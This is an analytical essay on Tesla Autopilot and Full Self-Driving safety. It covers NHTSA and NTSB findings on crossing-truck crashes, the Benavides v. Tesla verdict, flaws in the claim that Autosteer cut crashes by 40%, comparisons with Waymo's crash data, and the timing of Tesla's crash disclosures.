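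The engineers also built tests for collisions with a vehicle coming from the side at a junction and with one turning left across the car's path. No system responded reliably, whatever its configuration or settings. In the side-approach test, the system usually recognised the target "very late or not at all". The engineers blamed the short time the target was in view, the difficulty of predicting events before such crashes, and the risk of more false braking. They did not expect carmakers to offer a system that could handle these collisions soon.

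The first of those reasons applies less well to Williston, where the truck was in plain view for at least seven seconds, but the other two apply fully.

NHTSA then surveyed a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers to check whether the technology had improved since 2011, and found no sign that it had in models up to 2016. The agency also tested a 2015 Tesla Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a track. Each car approached a vehicle that was stopped, moving slowly or braking. The testers did these runs with a person driving, with adaptive cruise control on, and with both adaptive cruise control and automatic steering on.

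Both cars avoided a collision in most of the rear-end tests, and the cruise control generally braked hard enough without help from the emergency system. When the testers moved a realistic artificial vehicle across each car's path, neither responded effectively.

These results are good evidence that Tesla's emergency brake was normal for its time. They also show that the limit was public knowledge four years before Tesla released Autopilot. Tesla could not reasonably have expected the emergency brake to protect an inattentive driver from a crossing truck.

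Owners were less well informed. NHTSA pointed out that BMW's manual said its adaptive cruise control did not slow down for cross traffic. Tesla's manual listed a few situations where the system might miss a vehicle, then warned that it might fail for many other reasons. That broad warning was accurate, but it did not tell drivers what to watch for.

### Working as designed

NHTSA found no defect, reasoning that the Tesla's emergency brake had performed as designed and matched the industry's state of the art. This reasoning is convincing for the brake alone. In 2016 a carmaker could legally sell a car with no automatic braking, and a brake that prevents only some crashes is better than none. That March, 20 carmakers had promised to make automatic braking standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, estimated that the promise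 would prevent 28,000 crashes by 2025, all of them rear-end collisions. If NHTSA had treated failure to brake for crossing traffic as a defect in every such system, carmakers would have had a reason to delay a useful device.

But comparing a car with its competitors cannot reveal a flaw they all share. Such a flaw can still be a defect under the law, even if the product works as its maker intended. In "Wheels", the 1975 ruling that NHTSA cited on foreseeable misuse, General Motors had blamed broken truck wheels on owners who overloaded their pickups. The court held that a vehicle has a defect if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures that result from abuse the maker could reasonably foresee.

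Applying that rule to Autopilot takes an extra step, because in the 1975 case a part broke, whereas at Williston every part worked and the driver apparently relied on an ability the car did not have. To call this a defect, one must count the collision itself as the failure and show that the misuse behind it was foreseeable and common enough to matter. NHTSA did not find a defect, because Tesla's safeguards appeared to have dealt with the risk.

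That conclusion is weakest on the question of where drivers could use Autosteer. NHTSA's own list of factors for designers of Level 2 systems included whether to restrict a system on roads it was not intended for. The agency acknowledged that Autosteer "does not prevent operation on any road types", and that some Tesla crashes had happened at junctions and in other unsuitable places. Apart from Tesla's written instructions, the only safeguard the agency described against this misuse was more frequent hands-on warnings on some roads. According to the NTSB, the type of road did not affect the timing of these warnings in the software version Brown was using.

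### Keeping the car off the wrong roads

The NTSB drew a different conclusion from the same sensor limit. If a car cannot detect crossing traffic, its maker can define its operational design domain as limited-access roads, which have no crossing traffic, and program the automatic steering not to engage anywhere else. NHTSA's 2016 policy had applied this concept mainly to Levels 3 to 5. The NTSB argued that the concept matters just as much at Level 2, because Level 2 systems have more limitations.

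Tesla's manual already contained much of the rule. Besides the loose wording that could include US 27A, it had a narrower passage that referred to "freeways and highways where access is limited by entry and exit ramps", but the software did not enforce either one.

The car's software identified the type of road from satellite position, map data and the speed signs its camera read, and limited the car's speed accordingly. For most of his last trip Brown was on State Road 24, a two-lane road with no central divider. The software classed it as "non-preferred" and allowed no more than 5 mph above the speed limit. US 27A had a median, so the software classed it as "preferred" and would have allowed speeds up to 90 mph.

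Tesla could therefore have blocked Autosteer on some roads with little new technology. But it sorted roads by whether they had a divider, and it would have needed to sort them by whether other roads and driveways joined them directly.

Blocking Autosteer at Williston would have left Brown to steer, and a driver who has to steer must look at the road fairly often. The car still would not have braked. Tesla pointed out that no car in 2016 could brake for a crossing truck, but the NTSB's argument holds because the restriction it called for was already possible without a better sensor.

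In later litigation Tesla replied that, under SAE guidance, the driver of a Level 2 car decides when and where to use its features. That guidance describes the driver's role and does not stop a carmaker from adding a lock that restricts when and where those features work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had told NHTSA in 2016 that such systems should enforce their own limits rather than rely on users. A lock could still lead to more deaths if Autopilot makes ordinary highways safer overall, so the case for one depends partly on crash rates.

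### A second crossing truck

On 1 March 2019, Jeremy Banner's Tesla Model 3 hit a semitrailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. The car passed under the trailer at about 69 mph, and the impact tore off its roof and killed him. Autopilot was on, and neither Banner nor the car braked. The NTSB reported in 2020 that the truck driver had failed to yield and that Banner had relied too much on the automation. It also found that Tesla had contributed to the crash by failing to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for.

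Banner's crash is a better test of the NTSB's argument than the Williston crash, because he had switched on Autopilot only about ten seconds before the impact. The car did not detect his hands on the wheel for roughly the last eight seconds, so even the strict European rule, with its first warning after 15 seconds, would not have alerted him. A lock based on the type of road would have kept Autosteer from engaging. Banner might still have looked away while steering himself, but he would have had less reason to think he could do so safely.

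The 2019 Delray Beach crash also weakens the defence that the danger was unforeseeable. By then, Tesla had known for nearly three years that a driver using Autopilot could fail to react to a crossing truck, and the NTSB had recommended changes. Drivers could still use Autopilot on a highway with crossing traffic.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Less than two months later, another Florida crash led to a jury trial on the question. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

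Unlike Brown's car, McGee's had detected what it was about to hit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not apply the emergency brake. Tesla said it had designed the brake to respond to a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not to the side of a stationary one, and that there was no evidence any other car would have stopped.

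McGee's conduct helped Tesla's case. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. He said he understood that watching the road was his job, and he admitted that if he had been watching, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds, away.

Florida law offers two tests for a defective design:

- Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way.
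- Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

Tesla's publicity is relevant to what consumers expected. The court's order quotes Elon Musk describing improved radar braking in September 2016, four months after Brown's death. Musk said the car would brake for something dense even if its vision system did not recognise it, and that "it could be a truck crossing the road". Two and a half years later, the Delray Beach car did not brake for a truck crossing the road. There is no evidence that McGee heard Musk's claim, but the test concerns what ordinary consumers expect, and McGee testified that he expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car.

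The plaintiffs' experts cited General Motors' Super Cruise as an alternative design, saying the company already kept it from operating on roads outside its design domain. Their evidence about the emergency brake was weaker, because one expert could not say whether the brake had failed on its own or Autopilot had suppressed it. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let the design claims go to trial. She found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that allowing Autopilot to operate outside its design domain was unreasonably dangerous and had helped cause the crash.

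In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, and the company's share came to about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it. An earlier jury had cleared Tesla over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* notes that the Benavides case was the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party. Benavides Leon had never agreed to Tesla's terms or ignored a warning, so blaming the driver did not rebut her family's claim, though it might have rebutted a claim brought by the driver himself.

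Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups argue for reversal. They say the plaintiffs faulted the car for lacking a lockout on unsuitable roads, a camera watching the driver, and brakes that respond to hazards outside the lane. They argue that none of these features was customary in 2019 and that such brakes would have caused more false stops. They also warn that carmakers will hold back safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for leaving out others.

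The groups' argument is strong on the brakes, since the plaintiffs named no 2019 car that would have stopped. It is much weaker on the lock, because the Florida statute they cite judges a product by the "scientific and technical knowledge" of its time, not by what most carmakers were selling. If General Motors could restrict a system by road, the knowledge needed for the lock existed.

Tesla's better argument about the lock concerns causation. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that the lock would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. The court replied that a driver without Autopilot would probably have paid more attention. That is plausible, but nobody can prove that McGee would have.

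The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in the summer of 2026. The court appears not to have ruled as of early December.

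Even if the verdict stands, it will not establish a safety-related defect under federal law. A jury applying Florida law can award damages for one crash but cannot order a recall.

### Cameras in glare and fog

NHTSA is now considering a different sensor limit in Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and switched to cameras alone. Glare, fog and dust can blind a camera, so Tesla added software to detect when the view had deteriorated. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one fatal, in which this software may have failed. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not recognise the problem or alert the driver until immediately before impact. In some, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

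NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Regulators are looking at six more crashes that may be related, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

Tesla has since updated the software, but it concluded that the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. The company also told NHTSA that limits in its internal data had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency thinks some may have gone unreported.

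NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, defines the alleged defect narrowly, as the system's failure to detect that its view is poor and to warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA does not claim that a camera's weakness in fog is itself a defect. This standard is more useful than the one the agency applied in 2017, when it asked mainly whether the brakes matched those of other cars. Every sensor has limits, and a driver can make up for one if the car warns them in time.

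The standard that NHTSA is now using for fog and glare is harder to apply to a crossing truck. Software can measure that an image is washed out, but it can't warn the driver about a truck it hasn't detected. The best available substitute is the type of road, because software can identify a highway that trucks may cross even if it can't detect the trucks. The NTSB's argument for restricting Autosteer by road therefore follows from NHTSA's standard.

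In the July letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considered particularly relevant to the company's understanding of what cameras alone can do. The agency did not describe the contents, and little can be concluded from the title. Radar works in fog and glare, so removing it may well have contributed to these nine crashes, though Brown's car had radar and still did not identify the truck.

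### What would settle it

A track test could resolve much of the argument about automatic braking. Testers would send a full-size trailer across a car's path at several speeds, and in other runs have the truck creep forward and stop short. They would measure how many collisions each car prevents and how often it brakes unnecessarily. If some cars on sale did well on both measures, other makers could no longer say that false braking makes the feature impractical. That would not make the 2016 Tesla defective, because no carmaker had such a system then.

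Testing the argument about roads requires crash and mileage figures by road type, with Autosteer on and off. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the road type of each poor-visibility crash and for monthly mileage in each driving mode. If Tesla also broke down the mileage by road type, the agency could see whether Autosteer is more dangerous where traffic crosses. A clearly higher crash rate on those roads, among similar drivers and cars, would make it hard to treat the missing lock as a matter of the driver's choice.

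A court or regulator needs to decide whether a known sensor limit is a defect. The Eleventh Circuit could clarify whether a carmaker in Florida can be liable for leaving out a restriction that a competitor already used, but its ruling would not bind NHTSA. The agency could go further by finding that a system has a safety-related defect if it keeps operating in conditions that its maker knows it cannot handle. Tesla could then challenge the finding in court, where a judge would have to decide how far the 1975 decision about broken wheels applies to a car in which nothing broke.

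## Whether Autopilot reduced crashes

Keeping Autosteer off roads with crossing traffic could lead to more deaths if Autopilot makes driving on those roads safer overall. Tesla said in 2016 that Autopilot improved safety. In January 2017, NHTSA appeared to confirm this claim, writing that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had dropped by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer.

### One death in 130 million miles

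Tesla's first public evidence was based on a single death. CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016) reprints the company's statement, which compared one known death in just over 130 million Autopilot miles with one in 94 million miles for all US vehicles and one in about 60 million worldwide. Tesla also claimed a "statistically significant improvement in safety" over purely manual driving, but gave no other figures to support the claim.

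Per 100 million miles, that is 0.77 deaths on Autopilot and 1.06 for the country. To see how much chance could affect the Autopilot figure, let *m* be the average number of deaths that Autopilot's true risk would produce in 130 million miles. Then:

chance of no deaths = e^(−*m*)

chance of exactly one death = *m* × e^(−*m*)

The usual 95% interval excludes values of *m* so low that the chance of at least one death would be less than one in 40, and values so high that the chance of one death or none would be less than one in 40. That leaves values from 0.025 to 5.57, or about 0.02 to 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles. Autopilot's death rate could have been anywhere from about one-fiftieth of the national average to about four times the average.

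If Autopilot had been exactly as deadly as the US average, the expected number of deaths in 130 million miles would have been 1.4, with a 60% chance of one or none. A second death would have changed Tesla's figure to one in 65 million miles, worse than the US average. Even with no deaths, Tesla would have needed about 280 million miles to rule out an average death rate with 95% confidence. Bob Wallace, a correspondent quoted in CleanTechnica's article, objected on the day of the announcement that there was not enough data for a meaningful statement.

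### Almost 40 percent

Airbag deployments are much more common than deaths, so they give a more precise crash rate. NHTSA used them to compare the cars in its investigation before and after they received Autosteer. Tesla supplied the mileage and crash data for all 43,781 cars. Electrek's *Tesla’s crash rate was reduced by 40% after introduction of Autopilot* reports that the rate fell from 1.3 to 0.8 airbag crashes per million miles.

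The totals behind those rates became public later. NHTSA had counted 86 airbag deployments in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards, a 39% drop in the rate. If those counts were right, the drop was unlikely to be due to chance alone.

But NHTSA counted all the miles that the cars drove, whether or not Autopilot was on, so it compared cars with and without the software rather than automated driving with manual driving. For Autosteer alone to cut total crashes by almost 40%, owners would have had to use it where at least that share of their crashes would otherwise have happened, even if it prevented every one. That is hard to believe of a system meant for highways, which are among the safest roads per mile.

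Elon Musk publicised the 40% figure on the day NHTSA released it. Tesla cited it again in March 2018, after the fatal Model X crash in Mountain View, saying the government had found that Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40%. In May, NHTSA called its work a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" (Insurance Journal, 2018). The agency had only wanted to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which might have justified further investigation.

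### The missing miles

Quality Control Systems, a data analysis company in Maryland, asked NHTSA for the underlying data in February 2017 under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued in June, and in July NHTSA refused the request because it said disclosure would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a court opinion went against the agency, government lawyers released the data in November 2018, 641 days after the request.

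*NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), by Quality Control Systems, describes gaps in the mileage data NHTSA used. NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when it received Autosteer. Tesla apparently supplied two readings instead, the last one before installation and the first one after it. For many cars, the two readings were far apart or the earlier one was missing. NHTSA left out the miles it could not assign to the period before or after installation but kept the crashes.

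For example, suppose a group of cars has 13 airbag crashes in 10 million recorded miles before it receives Autosteer. The crash rate appears to be 1.3 per million miles. If the cars also drove 6 million unrecorded miles in that period, the true rate is 13 ÷ 16, or about 0.8. If the rate after installation is also 0.8, the apparent improvement of almost 40% comes entirely from the missing miles.

The table shows how NHTSA counted nearly all the real cars. Another 135 had other gaps in their records.

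| Mileage records around installation | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before | Crashes after | Miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both readings the same | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Readings some distance apart | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only the later reading | 14,260 | 15 | None counted | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | None counted | 32 | 41.5 million |

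NHTSA therefore included 18 pre-Autosteer crashes from cars for which it counted no pre-Autosteer miles. Removing only those crashes lowers the pre-Autosteer rate from 1.33 to 1.05 crashes per million miles and reduces the improvement from 39% to 22%.

The 8,881 cars whose readings were some distance apart are a bigger problem. They drove about 58 million miles between the two readings, and NHTSA counted none of those miles. This group's crash rate fell by about 77% if all the missing miles came after Autosteer was installed, but rose by about 60% if they all came before. Quality Control Systems found that the missing miles were concentrated in cars with the least recorded mileage before Autosteer, which suggests that NHTSA mainly undercounted the driving before installation.

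Only the 5,714 cars with matching readings, 13% of the total, had complete records for both periods. Their crash rate rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles.

This does not show that Autosteer caused crashes. There were so few crashes that, allowing for chance alone, the increase could be anywhere from about 4% to more than 140%. The data are also biased against Autosteer, because they leave out cars that were scrapped after crashing before the software was installed. Consistent with this, 83 of the 86 cars that crashed before installation went back on the road afterwards. Quality Control Systems acknowledged the problem of scrapped cars and said it could not judge whether the data were trustworthy. In its statistical model, cars that had driven further were less likely to have crashed, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

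NHTSA replied that it was reviewing the analysis "with interest". Tesla objected that Quality Control Systems had dismissed the data from all but 5,714 cars, and that its analysis covered only about 0.5% of the miles Teslas had driven by then. Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit* prints Tesla's objection and a reply from Randy Whitfield, the president of Quality Control Systems: "We dismissed nothing." Whitfield was right, since his report accounts for every group of cars. Tesla did not address the missing miles.

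Insurance Journal's *Study Questions Safety Claims About Tesla Autopilot's Steering Feature* (2019) reports that law professor Bryant Walker Smith thought an overworked agency had done a "back of the envelope calculation" that took on more significance than anyone intended. The 40% figure should not count as evidence. Without it, there is little reason to think that Autopilot prevented enough crashes in 2016 to offset the risk of misuse, although the same records do not show that Autopilot made driving more dangerous.

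Insurance claims showed a more modest effect. In 2018 the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) found that Model S cars with Autopilot enabled had 13% fewer claims for damage to the insured car. It found no significant effect on other kinds of claim, including those for injuries to other people.

### Roads, cars and drivers

Even with complete mileage records, a comparison of automated and manual driving could mislead if the two differed in some other way that affects crashes, a problem statisticians call confounding.

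Road type is the most obvious difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that cars have 0.4 crashes per million miles on freeways and 1.2 on other roads, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 95% of Autopilot miles and 30% of manual miles are on freeways, the overall rate is 0.44 with Autopilot and 0.96 without it. Autopilot appears to cut the crash rate by more than half, even though it has no effect in this example.

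This was a serious problem in Tesla's quarterly safety reports, which began in 2018. In the last quarter of that year, Tesla reported one crash per 2.9 million miles on Autopilot and one per 1.6 million without it. In *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, Goodall (2024) points out that drivers used Tesla's Level 2 features almost only on freeways until November 2022.

Tesla also changed its figures for manual driving. It had separated manual miles driven with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, from those driven without. In January 2023 it merged the two groups and revised its past reports. The merged crash rate should have fallen between the two old rates, and close to the one with safety features, because emergency braking is on by default in these cars. But in eight of the 11 quarters that Goodall could compare, it was higher than both. In the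 first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's crash rate had been 51% lower than that of manual driving with safety features. After the revision, it was 79% lower than that of all manual driving. Tesla said it had removed duplicate and invalid records, but Goodall could not explain the revised rates.

The age of the cars matters when Tesla compares itself with the country as a whole. Koopman notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average American car is more than 12 years old, and many cars of that age lack safety features that are now common. Drivers also affect the comparison because they choose when to use the automation. If a driver takes over in heavy rain, those dangerous miles count as manual instead of automated.

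A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in IIHS (2024), shows how such differences can mislead even a careful researcher. Jessica Cicchino, a senior researcher at the institute, examined police-reported crashes of Nissan Rogues in 17 states. Rogues with Nissan's Level 2 system hit the vehicle in front 62% less often than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. The reduction was 54% for Rogues that had emergency braking and adaptive cruise control but no automatic lane centring. The Level 2 cars also left their lanes less often.

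Cicchino also found that the benefit was as large on slower roads, where drivers have little use for the Level 2 system, as on freeways. It was greatest in the dark. Cars with the system were more likely to have better headlights, which alone can reduce night-time single-vehicle crashes by about 15%. Other equipment probably explained at least part of what had looked like a benefit of automation.

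### Level 2 systems now

The institute and HLDI, its sister organisation, have found little evidence that Level 2 systems prevent crashes beyond those that emergency braking and similar features already prevent. HLDI's study of insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars found no significant additional benefit from lane centring, and neither did Cicchino's study of lane-departure crashes in BMWs. The records did not show whether the system was on at the time of the crash. The cars were also five to 11 years old, so newer systems may do better.

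The evidence for emergency braking is much stronger. A newer HLDI study of Mazdas found that insurance claims fell further as the cars gained more safety features, according to Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026). IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* reports that the most noticeable added reductions came with front emergency braking that also detects pedestrians and with emergency braking in reverse.

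Tesla's own figures look far better. For the second quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.69 million miles with Autopilot and about one per 963,000 miles without it, according to Fortune (2026). That is an 86% lower crash rate, but the comparison combines different kinds of road.

Tesla has published a fairer comparison for Full Self-Driving (FSD). *Article 39*, part of the company's case for European approval, compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, on the same class of road. FSD's rate of major collisions was 69% lower on main roads (arterials), 50% lower on urban collector roads and 40% lower on local streets. Tesla concedes that it did not control for traffic, weather or time of day, and that the results do not prove cause and effect.

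These are the best figures in Tesla's favour, and confounding could explain some more easily than others. The 40% advantage on local streets would disappear if people drove manually in conditions about 1.7 times as dangerous, which is conceivable because drivers may take over in bad weather or heavy traffic. The advantage on main roads would disappear only if the manual miles were more than three times as dangerous, which is harder to believe. Even a real benefit would come from the car and its driver together, because drivers prevent some of FSD's mistakes from becoming crashes.

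Tesla reports in the same document that FSD caused no collisions in more than 793,000 miles of testing by its engineers in Europe. Its revised figures for manual driving average about 0.7 crashes per million miles. At that rate, a Tesla driver would have a better than even chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash.

Tesla's comparison with the US average is much weaker. In a letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal listed flaws in the comparison (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Tesla counts its own crashes by airbag deployments but takes the national figure from crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, which include many milder collisions. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting window is 30 seconds. A severe crash can also destroy the equipment that sends data to the company.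 A Reuters investigation found that Tesla's method had inflated FSD's advantage about threefold, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*.

Tesla defends the towed-vehicle data as the closest match available and says the comparison with its own manually driven cars is the most direct. But it has no directly comparable national crash rate for highways, so it estimates one by assuming that crashes nationwide are split between highways and other roads in the same proportion as crashes among its own manually driven cars.

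### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, the successor to Google's project, now has much stronger evidence than Tesla. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, while Google's early accident count covered about two million miles. Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

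| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% fewer |

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it publishes the crash and mileage data so others can check the results. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

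Newer cars explain little of the gap in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models.

The advantage has also lasted as the service has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80% below the human benchmark at 7.1 million miles and is 82% below it now. The reduction is largest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. It is only 48% for rear-end crashes, which were also the most common crashes of the early Google cars.

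David Zipper of MIT's Mobility Initiative wrote that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human-driven trip (Fortune, 2026). Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Its comparison excludes freeways and does not adjust for the time of day, and its human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. These are good reasons not to apply the results to other roads or other companies. But human drivers had more than five times as many injury crashes per mile in Waymo's comparison, and none of these objections seems enough to explain that difference.

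Deaths are still too rare to judge separately. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to find a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, although it has driven more than twice the distance that Tesla based its 2016 claim on.

Waymo's record supports Google's decision to remove the human driver, at least on city streets. That record cannot show whether Autopilot is safe, because Autopilot still depends on a driver to notice what the car misses.

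### A fair test of Autopilot

To improve on existing comparisons, researchers would need data on every serious crash and the miles driven in each mode, broken down by road type, weather, time of day and car model. They would also need to count crashes that happen shortly after a driver takes over. Records of the same drivers on the same roads, with and without Autopilot, would be even better, although drivers would still choose when to switch it on, which could skew the comparison.

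A randomised trial would avoid that problem. Tesla could make Autosteer available to a randomly chosen half of willing owners and withhold it from the rest for a few months. Researchers would compare the two groups' crash rates over all the miles they drove. Counting every mile, as NHTSA did, would be correct in such a trial because drivers' choices about when to use Autosteer would not distort the result.

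The trial would be large but feasible. At 0.8 airbag crashes per million miles, researchers would need roughly 1.9 billion miles in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction. Tesla says its US cars cover more than 30 billion miles a year, so the whole fleet could drive both groups' miles in less than two months. Detecting a 10% reduction in deaths would take the fleet about nine years.

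## Who must be told about a crash, and when

Google and Tesla each took nine days to tell a regulator about their 2016 crashes. California published Google's report six days later, so anyone could read it. Tesla's customers did not learn that a driver had died while using Autopilot until 45 days after the company told the regulator.

### California's ten-day rule

California's 2014 testing rules gave a company ten days to report any collision of a test car on a public road that caused injury, death or damage, however minor, regardless of who was at fault. The state's DMV then posted the report on its website.

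The company wrote the report itself and could leave things out, as Google did with the damage to the bus. But the report gave outsiders a date, a place and an account to compare with the transit agency's video, and researchers based their first crash studies on such reports.

Tesla would not have had to file such a report with the DMV even if Joshua Brown had died in California, because state law did not treat Autopilot as autonomous technology. The ten-day rule still did not apply in March 2018, when a Model X driver using Autopilot died in Mountain View. As a result, California published more about the Google car's 2 mph collision with a bus, which involved a trained test driver, than it would have about the death of a Tesla customer.

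### What federal law required

In 2016, no federal rule required carmakers to report individual fatal crashes promptly. The closest requirement was early-warning reporting, which Congress ordered in 2000 after a series of deaths involving Firestone tyres. Larger carmakers must send NHTSA a list of deaths and injuries within 60 days of the end of each quarter. A US death belongs on the list if someone has made a claim against the maker over it, or has sent the maker a notice alleging that a possible defect caused it.

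For a death in May 2016, the deadline was 29 August. This fits Tesla's statement, in Fortune's *Tesla Confirms It Knew About Fatal Crash Before $2 Billion Stock Offering*, that it had to tell regulators during its third quarter and did so early. Tesla may not have had to list the death at all. It said in July that nobody had brought a product liability claim over the crash, so the duty would have depended on whether someone had sent Tesla a notice blaming the car.

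A carmaker must also notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that its vehicles have a safety-related defect, but Tesla had not decided that its vehicles had one.

Tesla did not have to tell the NTSB either. Aircraft operators must notify the board of an accident immediately, but carmakers have no equivalent duty. The NTSB learned about Brown's death from NHTSA's investigation, 52 days after the crash.

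In 2016, NHTSA could already have required prompt notice of crashes like Brown's. Federal law lets it order any company to file reports, but it did not use that power for this purpose until later.

### Fifty-four days

The sequence of events, with the securities filings as Farrell Fritz's *Why is the SEC Investigating Tesla Motors?* (2016) lists them, was as follows:

- **7 May:** Brown dies. Tesla hears of the crash "shortly" afterwards from local authorities.
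- **10 May:** Tesla files its quarterly report to investors, which does not mention the crash.
- **16 May:** Tesla tells NHTSA about the death.
- **18 May:** Tesla files a preliminary prospectus for a share sale. On the same day, a Tesla investigator inspects the car in Florida and collects its full logs.
- **20 May:** Tesla files the final terms of the sale, again without mentioning the crash.
- **Last week of May:** Tesla finishes reviewing the logs.
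- **28 June:** NHTSA opens its preliminary evaluation.
- **30 June:** NHTSA and Tesla make the death public.

Tesla said on 30 June that it had informed NHTSA "immediately" after the crash. Nine days is not immediately, although the delay has a partial explanation. The damage stopped the car from sending its data, and Tesla has not said exactly when the authorities contacted it. (Some accounts shorten the gap. Gandel (2016), in *SEC Is Reportedly Investigating Tesla for Not Disclosing Autopilot Death*, gives 10 May as the date Tesla alerted regulators, but Tesla's own date is 16 May.)

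NHTSA stayed quiet about the death for longer than Tesla took to report it to the agency. Loomis and Task (2016), in *Elon Musk Says Autopilot Death 'Not Material' to Tesla Shareholders*, complained that the agency "sat on that news", and the dates support them. For 45 of the 54 days, both Tesla and the agency knew about the death, and neither had a legal duty to tell the public.

Other Tesla owners needed the news most urgently. By the end of May, Tesla had read the logs of a car that drove into a crossing truck at 74 mph without braking. Tens of thousands of customers kept using the same system for another month, and their manual did not specifically warn them about crossing traffic. Tesla and NHTSA could have warned them without deciding who was to blame.

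### Whether investors should have known

The public argument in July 2016 was mostly about shareholders. In the May offering, Tesla and Elon Musk sold about $2 billion of shares at $215 each. Musk's shares brought in nearly $600 million, which Tesla said he used to pay taxes. Loomis and Task argued that Tesla and Musk had withheld a "very material fact", because Brown had died using a technology that Tesla had vigorously marketed as safe.

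Under US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. It must significantly change the "total mix" of available information. When an event's consequences are uncertain, courts weigh their likelihood against their size. One death was unlikely to cost Tesla much directly. The greater risk to its value was that regulators or customers would turn against Autopilot.

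Musk replied by email that the death was "not material to the value of Tesla". He added that Autopilot in every car would have prevented about half a million of the world's million-plus annual road deaths. He did not show his working, but Tesla's published figures give roughly that answer, using an Autopilot death rate based only on Brown's death. That rate, one death per 130 million miles, is 54% below the worldwide rate of one per 60 million, and 54% of a million is 540,000.

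Tesla sent a longer reply, which Fortune (2016) printed in full. The reply disputed a follow-up article in which Fortune (2016) had reported that Tesla's filing of 10 May described a fatal Autopilot crash as material. Tesla was right, because the filing warned that product liability claims could seriously harm the company, not that a crash itself could.

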